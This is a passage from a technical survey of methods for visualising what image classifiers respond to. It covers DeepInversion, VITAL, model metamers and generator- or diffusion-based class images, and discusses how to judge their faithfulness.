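where $Z(\beta)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every picture keeps its natural probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its score. With $\beta = 1$, a picture that scores 3 points higher than another gains a factor of about 20 over it.

The proof is short. For any distribution $q$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, q_\beta) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_q[s(x)] - \log Z(\beta)$$

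We choose $\beta$ so that $q_\beta$ has an average score of exactly $m$. Any other candidate has an average score of at least $m$, so its last two terms are at least as large as those of $q_\beta$. Its first term is positive, while that of $q_\beta$ is zero, so no other candidate can do better. The average score increases with $\beta$, so each reachable target has one matching $\beta$, which a program can find by trial and bisection. Because $\beta$ corresponds to a target average score, its meaning is clearer than that of $\lambda$ usually is.

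In the two-feature example with Gaussian data, $\beta = 1$ moves the cloud of real images by (1, 0.05) without changing its shape. This raises the average score by 1.25 and gives a KL divergence of 0.625. Moving the cloud along the weights (1, 5) to reach the same average score would give a KL divergence of 2.89, because most of that movement is in the direction in which real images hardly vary.

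Zhou and colleagues compare this gradual reweighting with a hard cut-off, which keeps only pictures above a threshold, much as retrieval does. In a toy problem with two-dimensional data, they set both methods to reach the same average score. They measured distance from the original distribution as the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event, which runs from 0 to 1. At the highest target, this distance was 0.62 for the cut-off and 0.51 for the reweighting. They also prove that raising the threshold even slightly can make the KL divergence between the old and new cut-off distributions infinite. This happens in only one direction, because the new distribution gives zero probability to the few pictures it has dropped. In the other direction, a small change in the threshold gives a small divergence.

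### Why the best single image is untypical

Zhou and colleagues also show that, for any penalty $R$, the picture that maximises $s(x) - \lambda R(x)$ is the highest point of a density proportional to $e^{s(x) - \lambda R(x)}$. With many thousands of features, this point is very unlike almost every sample from the density, although with two features it is fairly representative.

To see why, take 150,528 independent dimensions, one for each pixel value, and standardise them so that each has a variance of 1 and a peak at 0. In one dimension, the squared distance of a sample from the peak is 1 on average. Over all dimensions the squared distances add up to about 150,528, so a typical sample lies

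$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 388$$

units from the peak. The total hardly varies, because the ups and downs of so many dimensions cancel, and nearly all samples lie between 385 and 391. The density is highest at the peak, but there is so little space close to it that samples almost never fall there. By the bound that Zhou and colleagues prove, the probability of landing within half the typical distance is at most $e^{-21{,}168}$, a decimal with more than 9,000 zeros after the point.

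If $D$ is the squared distance from the centre in these units, $D$ is about 150,528 for real data and 0 at the centre. The penalty pulls the picture much closer to the centre than any real example is. The picture loses the variation that distinguishes one photograph from another, such as background, lighting and texture.

Pixels in real photographs are far from independent, so the number 388 should not be taken literally. *Understanding the (un)interpretability of natural image distributions using generative models* (2019) describes image distributions as highly irregular and non-uniform, which makes their densities hard to interpret. But the conclusion holds with far fewer than 150,528 dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues found that photographs of one ImageNet class effectively vary in about 20 directions. With 20 independent standardised dimensions, a typical sample lies about 4.5 units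 from the peak, and about 1 in 3,600 samples falls within half that distance.

Stopping the search early or adding a little randomness does not solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues show that the results would still cluster around the peak unless the random part were about as large as the typical distance, and the procedure would then amount to sampling. They list MACO among the methods with this fault, but their argument about distance seems to fit it poorly, because MACO's fixed amplitudes keep the picture about as far from plain grey as photographs are.

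How much this matters depends on what the class image is for. An average height is a useful summary even if few people have exactly that height, and for Gaussian data the peak is also the average. A picture at the peak can give a fair idea of which features the score favours, but not of what high-scoring photographs look like or how much they differ from each other.

The natural way to recover ordinary variation is to draw many samples from $q_\beta$, which Zhou and colleagues do approximately with a diffusion model. But the samples also keep the correlations in the data. In the lawn mower example, reweighting with $\beta = 1$ moves the average by (1, 0.9), so the typical sample has extra grass even though the network does not use grass. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge the opposite risk, that a preference for natural images may miss unnatural-looking evidence that the network does use.

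## Matching the internal features of real photographs

A probability density for natural images is hard to write down, but a classifier already computes many features of the photographs it receives. A search can therefore stay near real data by recording the features that photographs produce in the network and penalising differences between those and the features of the generated image. These methods differ mainly in how much they record, from averages over the whole training set to the full range of activations for one class. Recording more about a class tends to make its generated images easier to recognise, but it also makes it harder to tell which of their contents matter to the network and which merely come from the photographs.

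### Averages stored during training

Many convolutional classifiers contain batch-normalisation layers. During training, such a layer subtracts each feature's mean across a batch of photographs and divides by its standard deviation. It also keeps running averages of these means and variances, which the finished network needs to process single photographs. A trained ResNet-50 therefore contains a summary of how its features responded to the training set.

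Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, used this summary as the reference for a method called DeepInversion. It starts from random noise and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x, c) + R_{\text{prior}}(x) + \alpha\, R_{\text{feature}}(x)$$

The first term is a classification loss, typically minus the log-probability of class $c$. The second contains the familiar penalties on pixel size and total variation. The third is a distance penalty:

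$$R_{\text{feature}}(x) = \sum_l \lVert \mu_l(x) - \hat\mu_l \rVert_2 + \sum_l \lVert \sigma^2_l(x) - \hat\sigma^2_l \rVert_2$$

Here $\mu_l(x)$ and $\sigma^2_l(x)$ are the means and variances of the features in layer $l$ for the synthetic pictures, and $\hat\mu_l$ and $\hat\sigma^2_l$ are the stored values. The search needs no photographs, because the stored values already summarise more than a million of them. This suited the method's purpose of helping people who have a network but not its training data.

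The method generates images in batches because the stored values describe the training set as a whole. Suppose a feature responds to sky, and sky fills a fifth of the average training photograph. A single picture of a goldfish would need to be one-fifth sky to match the stored mean. In a large batch, pictures of other subjects, such as balloons, can contain enough sky for the batch mean to match, so the goldfish picture doesn't need any. Yin and colleagues used batches of 1,216 ImageNet pictures.

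Batch size has a large effect on DeepInversion's results. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) ran the method on a ResNet-50, making pictures in batches of 64 and one at a time. CLIP correctly classified 29.9% of the pictures made in batches but only 4.7% of those made singly. The ResNet-50 correctly classified every picture in both sets.

Vision transformers usually normalise each input by its own statistics, so they have no stored statistics for DeepInversion to match. A small set of photographs can supply them instead. On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues trained a new network on DeepInversion pictures alone and tested it on real photographs. It reached 84.4% accuracy when the pictures were made using stored statistics, 83.6% with statistics from 100 photographs, and 61.8% with statistics from one.

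The feature term made the largest difference in the same kind of test. With a ResNet-34 as the source, a new network trained on pictures made with the classification loss alone reached 13.6% accuracy. Adding the penalties on pixel size and total variation raised this to 30.0%, and adding the feature term raised it to 91.4%, compared with 95.4% for the source network. The new network also learned from the source network's outputs, so its accuracy doesn't show that the pictures depict their classes accurately. On ImageNet, a network trained for 90 passes on 140,000 DeepInversion pictures reached 68.0%, while one trained on 127,000 photographs from MS COCO, an unrelated collection, reached 72.3%. The pictures apparently need only be natural enough for the source network's outputs to be informative.

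DeepInversion pictures often include a suitable background, such as clouds around a balloon or water around a catamaran. The stored averages cover all 1,000 classes together, so they don't record that balloons and clouds go together. The pairing probably comes from the classification loss, which makes the clouds fairly good evidence that the network associates them with balloons.

Content missing from a class image is weaker evidence of what the network has learned than content that appears. In a variant meant to produce more varied pictures, Yin and colleagues also rewarded pictures on which the old network and the new one disagreed. Pictures of hand-held computers then began to include hands. The old network had evidently already linked hands with that class, but the plain search had not produced them.

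### Aiming at the features of similar photographs

Averages over all classes don't show what one class looks like. Stergiou (2021), in *The Mind's Eye*, instead took targets from particular groups of photographs. The method runs a set of photographs through the network up to a chosen layer and clusters them by their features, so that screws seen from different angles can have separate targets. For each cluster, the target $t$ is a weighted average of the features of the ten photographs nearest the centre. The starting picture is an average of their pixels with the same weights.

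The search then works on the features with the highest target values. It maximises the product of the picture's activations $a$ and the target, and minimises the distance between the two. With a single feature and the simplest form of the distance, the objective is

$$\max_a \; a\,t - \tfrac{1}{2}(a - t)^2$$

The slope is zero where $t - (a - t) = 0$, so the best activation is $a = 2t$. Maximising the product alone would increase the activation without limit, while minimising the distance alone would give $a = t$. Combining them favours a picture that shows the typical features of the group at double strength, something like a caricature. The full method also penalises activity in the previous layer and blurs the picture during the search.

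Stergiou shows pictures for bananas, padlocks and screws. In later layers, the screws look metallic and have recognisable heads. The paper contains no measurements, so it is unclear how much the distance term contributes. Some of the visible structure may come from the starting picture, which contains ten real photographs.

### Matching sorted activations

VITAL matches the activations of real photographs instead of maximising an activation. To make a class image, Görgün and colleagues randomly choose 50 training photographs of the class as a reference set. They then search for a picture whose activations have the same distribution as the reference set's in each channel of several layers. A channel is the grid of activations that one filter produces as it moves across the picture.

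The comparison works by sorting. Take a channel with only four positions and two reference photographs:

1. The photographs cause activations of (0, 6, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 4, 0).
2. Sorted from lowest to highest, these are (0, 0, 2, 6) and (0, 0, 0, 4).
3. Averaging them rank by rank gives (0, 0, 1, 5).
4. The synthetic picture causes activations of (5, 0, 3, 4). Its highest activation gets the highest target, its second highest gets the second highest target, and so on.

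| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation in the picture | 5 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Target | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Squared difference | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The loss for this channel is the average of the squared differences, 18/4 = 4.5. Gradient descent lowers the activations at positions 3 and 4 and leaves the one at position 1 unchanged. If the channel detects the shiny skin of a pepper, this removes the extra patches of skin and keeps one, whereas activation maximisation would normally strengthen all of them.

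In general, for a channel with $P$ positions and $N$ reference photographs, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P}\Big(z_{(j)} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r^{\,i}_{(j)}\Big)^2$$

where $z_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th lowest activation in the picture and $r^{\,i}_{(j)}$ the $j$-th lowest in photograph $i$. The method averages this over channels and adds up the layers.

Sorting the responses before averaging them keeps the peak, even though the pepper is in a different place in each photograph. If we averaged the two photographs' responses position by position, without sorting, the target would be (0, 3, 2, 1), which has no strong response anywhere.

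Matching only means and variances, as DeepInversion does, would be less strict than matching whole distributions. The values (−0.56, −0.56, 3.56, 3.56) have the same mean and variance as (0, 0, 1, 5), so two strong responses could replace one without increasing the penalty. (Activations can be negative at the point where batch normalisation measures them.) Görgün and colleagues chose to match whole distributions because the activations they examined didn't consistently follow a bell curve or any other standard shape.

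Sorting also discards position. Moving a cat's eye to where its paw should be doesn't change the sorted values in the eye channel, so only later layers, which respond to combinations of parts, can detect the mistake. The supplement to *VITAL* attributes lost detail and unrealistic structure to the matching, most visibly in the images of a Persian cat and a husky. Images of ambulances and vacuum cleaners, which appear in complex scenes, were also hard to interpret.

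For ResNet50, the published class images match the features of real photographs in five blocks of layers, from the first convolution to the last block before the class scores. Matching only early blocks gave mainly colours and textures. Deeper blocks added shapes, but also more high-frequency noise. The five blocks have equal weight in ResNet50, whereas the last block counts 100 times as much as the others in DenseNet121 and a tenth as much in ViT-L-32, a vision transformer. These weights partly act as the penalty strength, so comparisons between networks partly reflect the choice of weights. The search also uses small random shifts and can include weak penalties on pixel size and total variation.

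VITAL can also weight each activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much it contributed to the target neuron. The usual method is layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts at the target neuron and divides its activation among the neurons that fed it, layer by layer. The weighting matters for internal neurons. For example, a neuron that detects animal ears often fires in photographs with grass, and matching unweighted activations would reproduce the grass. For class images, VITAL matches unweighted activations by default.

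### Recognition by networks and people

Görgün and colleagues used each method to make three images per ImageNet class, then tested the images on the source network and on CLIP. The table gives the results for ResNet50. The last column is the Fréchet distance between the generated images and real photographs, computed from ResNet50's own features.

| Pictures | ResNet50 recognises | CLIP names the class | Distance from photographs |
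|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 58.8 |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | 35.8 |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 360.7 |
| Wave-based method | 21.3% | 6.7% | 422.4 |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% | – |

The real photographs are ones that had been classified correctly. VITAL also did well on other network designs. CLIP identified the class of 63.5% of VITAL's pictures from ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, against 65.7% of the corresponding photographs. For one vision transformer, the rate was higher for VITAL's pictures (68.2%) than for real photographs (64.8%). This is plausible because a picture based on the average of 50 photographs should be more typical of its class than most single photographs are.

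MACO, which searches with the strength of every wave fixed, did surprisingly badly for a method that maximises the class score. Part of the reason may be that maximising the class score doesn't suppress rival classes, as maximising the log-probability does. ResNet50 gave MACO's picture of a Maltese dog a 41% probability of being a silky terrier and 20% of being a coral reef. But other classifiers had recognised most of the MACO pictures that Fel and colleagues made from a ResNet, so the source network's result of 29.4% probably depends heavily on the settings. With larger pictures, 1,024 pixels wide, it fell to 2.1%.

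DeepInversion's results also depend on which model classifies the pictures. In Yin and colleagues' tests, four other ImageNet classifiers recognised between 80.1% and 94.4% of pictures made from a ResNet-50, compared with 6.7% to 28.0% of pictures made without the feature term. CLIP's 29.9% is much lower. The smaller batches may explain some of the gap. Another likely reason is that classifiers trained on the same photographs rely on shared patterns that CLIP and people don't use, as the experiments with fooling images suggested.

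Görgün and colleagues also ran a three-part study with 58 people. In the first two parts, participants rated from 1 to 5 how well a class image fitted a given word, and how well a picture of an internal neuron fitted real image patches that strongly activate that neuron. In the third part, they described an unlabelled class image in a word or short phrase, and a language model measured how close the description was to the class name. VITAL did best in all three parts. In the third, its median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than that of the other methods, and its 5th percentile was about 0.5, against 0.25 for the others.

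The free descriptions are the most convincing evidence, because nobody told the participants what they should see. The ratings of the pictures for internal neurons are harder to interpret. VITAL builds those pictures from strongly activating patches, so they are likely to resemble such patches anyway.

The supplement to *VITAL* reports a second study with 42 people, which followed an established multiple-choice procedure and found smaller differences. For class neurons, participants were right 100% of the time with VITAL and with DeepInversion, 92.9% with MACO and 90.5% with the wave-based method. The study covered only four classes. People may be able to use a poor class image to choose correctly between a few options, even when they could not name its subject unaided.

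### What the scores can and cannot establish

Some of these scores reward a method for doing what it optimises. The clearest case is recognition by the source network. Each ResNet50 class score is a weighted sum of the channel averages in the last block, plus a constant. If a VITAL picture matches the reference set perfectly in that block, the average of each channel equals its average over the $N$ photographs. It follows that

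$$S_c(x^*) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_c(x_i)$$

and the same holds for every other class. The picture gets the average scores of the photographs, so it would be odd if ResNet50 failed to recognise it. The published probabilities fit this well. VITAL's tiger had a 86.1% probability of being a tiger and 13.8% of being a tiger cat, while the figures for real ImageNet images were 86.3% and 13.6%. DeepInversion's tiger, which the search had pushed towards the class, reached 99.8%.

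The Fréchet distance has the same weakness, because it compares the averages and spread of features from the same layer. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that this distance is aligned with their objective. The search used neither CLIP nor human judgements, so the recognition tests based on them don't have this problem and are good evidence that VITAL's pictures are recognisable.

Good results with CLIP and with people are much weaker evidence that the pictures show what the network uses. A set of 50 real lawn mower photographs would also do well on both, and would contain plenty of grass whether or not the network used grass to recognise lawn mowers. VITAL's default class images have the same problem, because the loss doesn't include the class score. The class affects the images only through the choice of photographs.

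VITAL would therefore draw the grass even if the lawn mower neuron's weight on a grass-detecting channel were zero or negative. Replacing all the weights between the last block and the class scores would not change VITAL's default class images.

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* groups VITAL with activation maximisation, but a class image made with VITAL's default settings corresponds to using a distance penalty so strong that the class score no longer matters.

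The network still has some influence on the image. Reproducing details that don't affect the matched layers doesn't improve the match, so recognisable stripes on a zebra suggest that those layers respond to stripes. But a network can represent stripes or grass without using them to identify a particular class.

Researchers could find out where the grass came from by keeping the reference photographs fixed and changing what the network uses. For example, they could train one classifier on ordinary photographs of lawn mowers and another on lawn mowers pasted onto random backgrounds. They would first check with edited photographs that only the first classifier relies on grass, then make class images for both from the same 50 reference photographs. If grass appeared equally in both images, it would likely have come from the photographs. If it appeared only in the first classifier's image, it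 would reflect what that network uses.

The supplement to *VITAL* reports the reverse experiment, which changed the photographs and kept the network fixed. Adding images from other classes to the reference set made the class images steadily worse for CLIP, but ResNet50 hardly reacted:

| Images added from other classes | CLIP names the class | ResNet50 recognises |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.6% | 99.9% |
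| 5 | 61.0% | 100.0% |
| 10 | 56.2% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 47.3% | 99.9% |

Görgün and colleagues present this as a sign of stability, since even the worst version beat the older methods. It also shows that the picture's contents depend on the photographs, and that checking whether the source network recognises the picture cannot reveal the change.

Relevance weighting answers part of the objection because it restores the class neuron's weights. With this weighting, the picture for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, kept the cap and the colour of the spores but lost the stem. Görgün and colleagues conclude that ResNet50 uses only the cap and the colour, and describe a trade-off between pictures that people understand and pictures that are faithful to the network's reasoning. The pictures in the main comparison are the more understandable kind. A faithful version would also need accurate relevance estimates.

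### Matching features in unrecognisable pictures

Despite VITAL's success, a picture with the same features as a photograph often does not look like that photograph. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. In vision research, metamers are different stimuli that people cannot tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look the same colour. A model metamer is a picture that causes nearly the same activations as a given photograph at one stage of a network.

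Feather and colleagues took 400 ImageNet validation photographs, 25 from each of 16 everyday categories such as bear, chair and truck. For each photograph and network stage, they started from noise and changed the pixels for 24,000 steps to minimise

$$\frac{\lVert A - A' \rVert}{\lVert A \rVert}$$

where $A$ contains the photograph's activations and $A'$ those of the synthetic picture. This match is stricter than VITAL's within the chosen stage, because each activation has to agree at its own position. Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if the network put it in the same category as the photograph and its activations matched better than those of random pairs of training images, judged against a million pairs. The correlations were typically close to 1.

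Online participants saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask, and chose one of 16 categories, so guessing would give 6.25% accuracy. In earlier laboratory tests of the same task, people got about 89% of natural photographs right, and the online participants did at least as well. They also recognised metamers from early stages, which closely resemble the original photographs. Recognition fell from stage to stage and came close to chance at the last ones, where many metamers looked like noise. This happened in all ten standard networks that Feather and colleagues tested, including five trained on larger datasets. At the late stages, participants' answers showed no reliable pattern, so they were not consistently choosing a particular wrong category.

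A distance penalty measured only in a late layer can therefore be almost zero for a picture of static. The networks classified the metamers as accurately as the photographs, so correct classification by the source network is weak evidence that an image looks like a real photograph.

VITAL's pictures are most likely recognisable because it matches early layers as well as late ones. Early layers keep much of the information about colours and edges, whereas a metamer from a late stage can have quite different activations in the earlier ones. VITAL's comparison of layers, in which deeper blocks added high-frequency noise, also suggests this. If so, the pictures are readable partly because of layers far from the class decision, and the features that determine the class score would be compatible with very different pictures.

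Feather and colleagues followed Mahendran and Vedaldi in penalising total variation and extreme pixel values when they generated metamers from a standard AlexNet. People recognised these metamers more often than those made without the penalties, but still much less often than natural photographs. The penalties also tended to worsen the match between activations. Feather and colleagues left them out of their main experiments because they would hide how far a network's features are from human perception.

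Robust training helped more. Metamers from robust networks were clearly easier to recognise, though those from late stages were still harder to recognise than real photographs. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this effect. However, among 25 robust networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers (the correlation was 0.31), so something about the training besides the robustness it produces seems to matter.

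The metamers were also largely specific to each network. Other networks generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet50. Across all the networks, the metamers that other networks recognised were mostly the ones that people recognised. Each network seems to ignore some differences that people and other networks detect, so the search can fill the picture with them.

*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) builds on this by matching the features of several networks at once, switching between them every few steps. Late-stage metamers of single networks remained unrecognisable, but matching several networks made metamers easier to recognise. The drawback for class images is that a picture matched to several networks leaves out what is peculiar to each one, which may be what someone examining a single network wants to find.

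## Using an image generator to stay near real data

A search can also stay near real data without measuring any distance, by considering only pictures that a trained image generator can produce. A generator $G$ turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a picture. The search then looks for the best code instead of the best pixels:

$$z^* = \arg\max_z S_c(G(z))$$

The finished class image is $G(z^*)$. If the generator can draw only realistic pictures, the search cannot produce static, however high static's class score. Real data still influence the result through the photographs used to train the generator, but the person examining the classifier may know little about those photographs.

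### Searching over codes

In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues used generators that Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained to run part of CaffeNet backwards. Their preferred generator takes the 4,096 features that a photograph causes in CaffeNet's sixth layer and rebuilds the photograph. Its training rewarded pixels and features close to the original's, and pictures that a further network could not tell from real photographs. The search works as follows:

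1. Start with a code of 4,096 numbers.
2. The generator turns the code into a picture.
3. The classifier computes the class score of the picture.
4. Backpropagation carries the gradient from the score to the pixels, and on through the generator to the code.
5. Change the code slightly and return to step 2. The weights of both networks stay fixed.

The search still needed penalties when it used the generator. It maximised $S_c(G(y)) - \lambda\lVert y\rVert$, where $y$ is the code and $\lambda$ is 0.005. It also clipped each number in the code to between zero and a limit of three standard deviations, computed from the features of validation photographs. Clipping improved the pictures substantially, presumably because the generator had been trained only on codes computed from photographs.

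This method largely avoids the scattered fragments that smoothness restrictions allow, but codes from CaffeNet's third and fifth layers still gave highly repeated fragments. Each number in such a code affects only a small patch of the picture, so the search can control how many robins appear only by adjusting separate patches. Features in the sixth layer depend on the whole picture and can represent the number, position and size of objects.

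Nguyen and colleagues chose the penalty strength, step size and number of steps that gave the best-looking pictures. They found no correlation between how strongly a neuron responded and how recognisable its picture was, so a realistic picture here doesn't indicate a strong response.

The same generator worked well for an AlexNet that classifies 205 kinds of place. It produced decent but less sharp pictures for a heavily modified CaffeNet that classifies human actions in video frames. The pictures were worse for GoogLeNet and worst for ResNet-50, whose design differs most from CaffeNet's, although both networks were trained on ImageNet. The generator may suit only networks like the one it inverts, or the gradient may weaken as it passes through a deeper network. In either case, a poor picture for ResNet-50 is not evidence that the network has learned less about the object.

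A 2017 successor, plug and play generative networks, added a learned model of which codes are plausible. *GAN-Based Generation and Automatic Selection of Explanations for Neural Networks* (Mishra, Stoller and colleagues, 2019) describes this model as a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to restore corrupted inputs. The 2019 paper studies a classifier that detects singing, using its own generator, which turns 128 random numbers into spectrograms (pictures of sound). It adds $\lambda \log p(z)$ to the objective, where $z$ is the vector of random numbers and $p$ is the Gaussian distribution they are drawn from. Up to a constant, this term penalises squared distance from the centre of the code space.

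The results still depended heavily on the penalty strength, step size and number of steps. With the worst of 27 settings, the spectrograms had peak energies about ten times those of real recordings, and the classifier's response reached 78. A search through a generator can therefore still leave the region of real data if nothing constrains the generator's input code. To choose a setting automatically, Mishra and colleagues compared the mean and spread of the responses with those for the 50 highest-scoring real excerpts.

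### Steering a diffusion model

Recent work mostly uses diffusion models, which make a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing some of it at each step. Stable Diffusion, which several of the methods below use, also takes a text prompt that guides every step.

*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) treats the whole sequence of steps as one function. It uses a version of the process with no randomness after the start, so the starting noise and the text guidance determine the picture. Gradient ascent changes both to increase either a class probability or the activation of a feature in the layer just below the class scores.

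For four features that all respond to water, the method generated a different kind of water for each, and each feature responded strongly only to its own pictures. The generated pictures also activated their features more strongly than any training photograph did. The search used some real data, because its first prompt named an object from the training photographs with the highest activations.

Augustin and colleagues also edited photographs so that a classifier would assign them to a different class. In a study with 30 people, participants preferred these edits to those of an earlier diffusion method in 59.5% of cases and preferred the earlier method in 18.1%.

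*Diffexplainer* (Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues, 2024) searches over the prompt alone. Part of the prompt is a vector that need not match any real word, and each search step uses fresh noise, so the prompt has to work for many pictures. The method can target class neurons or internal features. In a study with 100 students, its pictures scored 3.08 out of 5 for resemblance to the highlighted parts of real photographs, compared with 2.40 for pictures from a method that strengthens a feature by altering pixels.

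*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi et al., 2025) restricts the search to real words. A language model fills the gaps in a sentence such as "a picture of a … with … and …", Stable Diffusion generates an image from the sentence, and the gradient from the classifier adjusts a vector that influences the word choice. The method also targets class neurons and features in the layer below them. To test the prompts, the researchers generated 100 pictures for each of 30 ImageNet classes and counted how many activated the class. For half of the classes, people had judged the five most important features to be context, such as the snow around a dog sled, and for the other half, part of the object.

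| Prompt | Context classes | Object classes | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name alone | 43.1 | 86.4 | 64.7 |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41.2 | 78.5 | 59.9 |
| Captions from DiffExplainer | 33.2 | 47.7 | 39.8 |
| DEXTER | 63.0 | 87.9 | 75.4 |

For the object classes, prompting Stable Diffusion with the class name did almost as well as ten minutes of optimisation. Optimisation helped much more for the context classes, where the name alone does not reliably produce the context that the classifier uses. The results varied widely between classes, so the averages are rough.

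DEXTER's pictures also scored 0.94 out of 1 on an automatic measure of image quality, compared with 0.74 for the 2016 generator. The difference mainly reflects progress in image generators. A second version of the measure gives higher scores to pictures that resemble "a good photo" of the named class, so a faithful picture of a context class would score lower if the object were missing.

*ProDG* uses FLUX, a newer text-to-image model, and targets internal features only. It first rotates a layer's channels so that each new channel responds, as far as possible, to a single visual concept. It then searches for prompts whose pictures activate one channel and few others. Reversing the rotation before computing the class scores leaves every prediction unchanged. This is true of any rotation, even a random one, so it does not show that the pictures are right, although the paper presents it as a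 guarantee of faithfulness.

Each search begins with the class name whose pictures suit the channel best, and a penalty keeps the prompt close to that name. A second penalty, on similarity between two pictures of the same concept, encourages variety. In a user study on ImageNet, participants chose the matching explanation 73% of the time with this method, compared with 57% and 59% for two methods that take their examples from photographs.

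The method needs none of the classifier's original data, but FLUX was itself trained on a large number of images. The paper acknowledges a "generative prior bias" and recommends a specialised generator for specialised fields. Medicine is one of its main reasons for avoiding the original data, yet training a medical generator would require medical images.

### Steering each denoising step

Zhou and colleagues, in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, do without prompts. Their sampler, EnergyDPS, is the practical form of the gradual reweighting of natural images described earlier. At each step, the diffusion model predicts the finished picture $\hat{x}_0$ from the current noisy one, $x_i$. The sampler removes some noise as usual, which gives $x'_{i-1}$, and then adds a push towards higher activation:

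$$x_{i-1} = x'_{i-1} + \zeta_i\,\beta\,\nabla_{x_i} s(\hat{x}_0)$$

Here $s$ is the activation, $\beta$ is the strength of the push and $\zeta_i$ is a step size. The push stops once the activation passes a set limit.

The experiments target internal features of DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network, rather than class neurons. For 100 features, Zhou and colleagues tuned three methods to reach similar activations and showed raters four pictures per feature without naming the method. The raters scored how clearly the pictures shared a concept on a scale from 1 to 4, and the sampler averaged about 2.9, while MACO and DiffExplainer both averaged about 2. There were only four raters, and their scores differed a lot. One gave MACO an average of 1.02 and another gave it 2.77.

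DEXTER's best picture reached an activation of only 1.4 on the one internal feature with a reported result, whereas the other methods reached about 15. Zhou and colleagues argue that many internal features are too fine-grained to describe in words, so prompts cannot express them. This would explain why prompt methods do better on classes, which have names.

The strength of the push affects what the pictures show. For one feature, weak pushes gave green surfaces with lines like those of a tennis court, often without a ball. Strong pushes gave a clear tennis ball in varied surroundings, so someone who looked only at those pictures would miss the court.

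### Which model supplied a detail

If a class image for a bird shows an eye, the same picture could have come about in two ways. The classifier may respond to eyes, in which case the search found a code that makes the generator draw one. Or the classifier may respond only to the feathers, and the generator added an eye because the birds in its training photographs had eyes.

A generator can even add something that lowers the class score. Let the code be a single number $z$, and suppose the generator draws $z$ units of lawn mower together with $0.9z$ units of grass. If the class score is the amount of mower minus half the amount of grass, then

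$$S(G(z)) = z - 0.5 \times 0.9z = 0.55z$$

The score rises with $z$, so the search keeps adding grass, even though grass itself lowers the classifier's score for the class. If the code had a second number that controlled grass separately, the search would remove the grass. The risk is therefore greatest for details that the generator cannot easily draw separately.

This weakens the original lawn mower argument, because the picture that Nguyen and colleagues offered as evidence came from their generator. The generator had learned to reconstruct ImageNet photographs, so it may have added the grass itself.

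Zhou and colleagues give an example from a real network. They added a second push, towards a fixed caption, while keeping the internal feature's activation between about 16 and 18. As they strengthened this push, the content of the pictures changed completely. Very different pictures can therefore activate a feature about equally, so the feature alone doesn't determine which picture a search finds. In an ordinary search through a generator, the result also depends partly on the generator.

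One reply to this worry comes from an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, who trained three networks on 2,000 classes each, 1,000 of ordinary ImageNet photographs and 1,000 of altered ones. The altered photographs were cut into quarters and shuffled for the first network, had their colour channels swapped for the second, and were blurred for the third. The class images for altered classes showed cut-up objects, wrong colours or washed-out detail, while those for ordinary classes often looked normal. The generator was the same throughout, so the classifier must have been responsible for the difference. This is good evidence about layout, colour and sharpness, but weaker evidence about surroundings such as grass, because the experiment did not separate objects from their usual surroundings.

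Pennisi and colleagues accept the objection to the older generator but argue that it does not apply to theirs, DiffExplainer. For CaffeNet's "bee" class, the older generator drew bees, whereas DiffExplainer drew flowers with no bee. For "flagpole", DiffExplainer drew a US flag. They conclude that the older generator can draw only what fits its training data, which hides the classifier's reliance on context.

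The flowers suggest that the generator was not simply drawing the named object. But ImageNet contains many flowers without bees, so the older generator should have been able to draw those too. Its search may have produced bees because they scored higher. Pennisi and colleagues also report that their search sometimes gets stuck, depending on where it starts. If CaffeNet labels a picture of flowers "bee", flowers can be enough for that label, but the bee's body may also matter.

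Carnemolla and colleagues tested whether starting the search with misleading words, such as "lion" for the tiger class, would affect the result. The search recovered features of the right class each time. This rules out one way the prompt could bias the picture, but Stable Diffusion would still add its usual background for a tiger, whatever the starting word was.

### Ways to check

As a check, Zhou and colleagues kept the classifier but replaced their ImageNet diffusion model with one trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces. An automatic quality score fell from 0.58 to 0.48, still above MACO's 0.42, and a second score barely changed. They take this to suggest that a narrow generator can distort explanations. However, both scores measure how good the pictures look, not whether the faces model led to a different idea of what each feature responds to. Asking people to name the concept for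 both sets of pictures would have been more informative.

Such a swap is a fair test of the eye only if both generators can draw a bird with an eye and without one. They should also have been trained on different kinds of photographs, because two models trained on similar pictures from the web probably share many biases, which would make their agreement weaker evidence.

The opposite check is to keep the generator and change the classifier. Augustin and colleagues start from an ordinary Stable Diffusion picture of a class and maximise the difference between two classifiers' probabilities for it:

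$$\max_x \; P^{f}_c(x) - P^{g}_c(x)$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are the classifiers, and $x$ ranges over the images the generator can make. A detail that raises both probabilities equally does not change the objective, so the generator's biases have less influence on the result. With a robust network as $f$ and a standard one as $g$, objects kept their shape but took on smooth, cartoon-like surfaces. This agrees with earlier evidence that robust networks rely more on shape.

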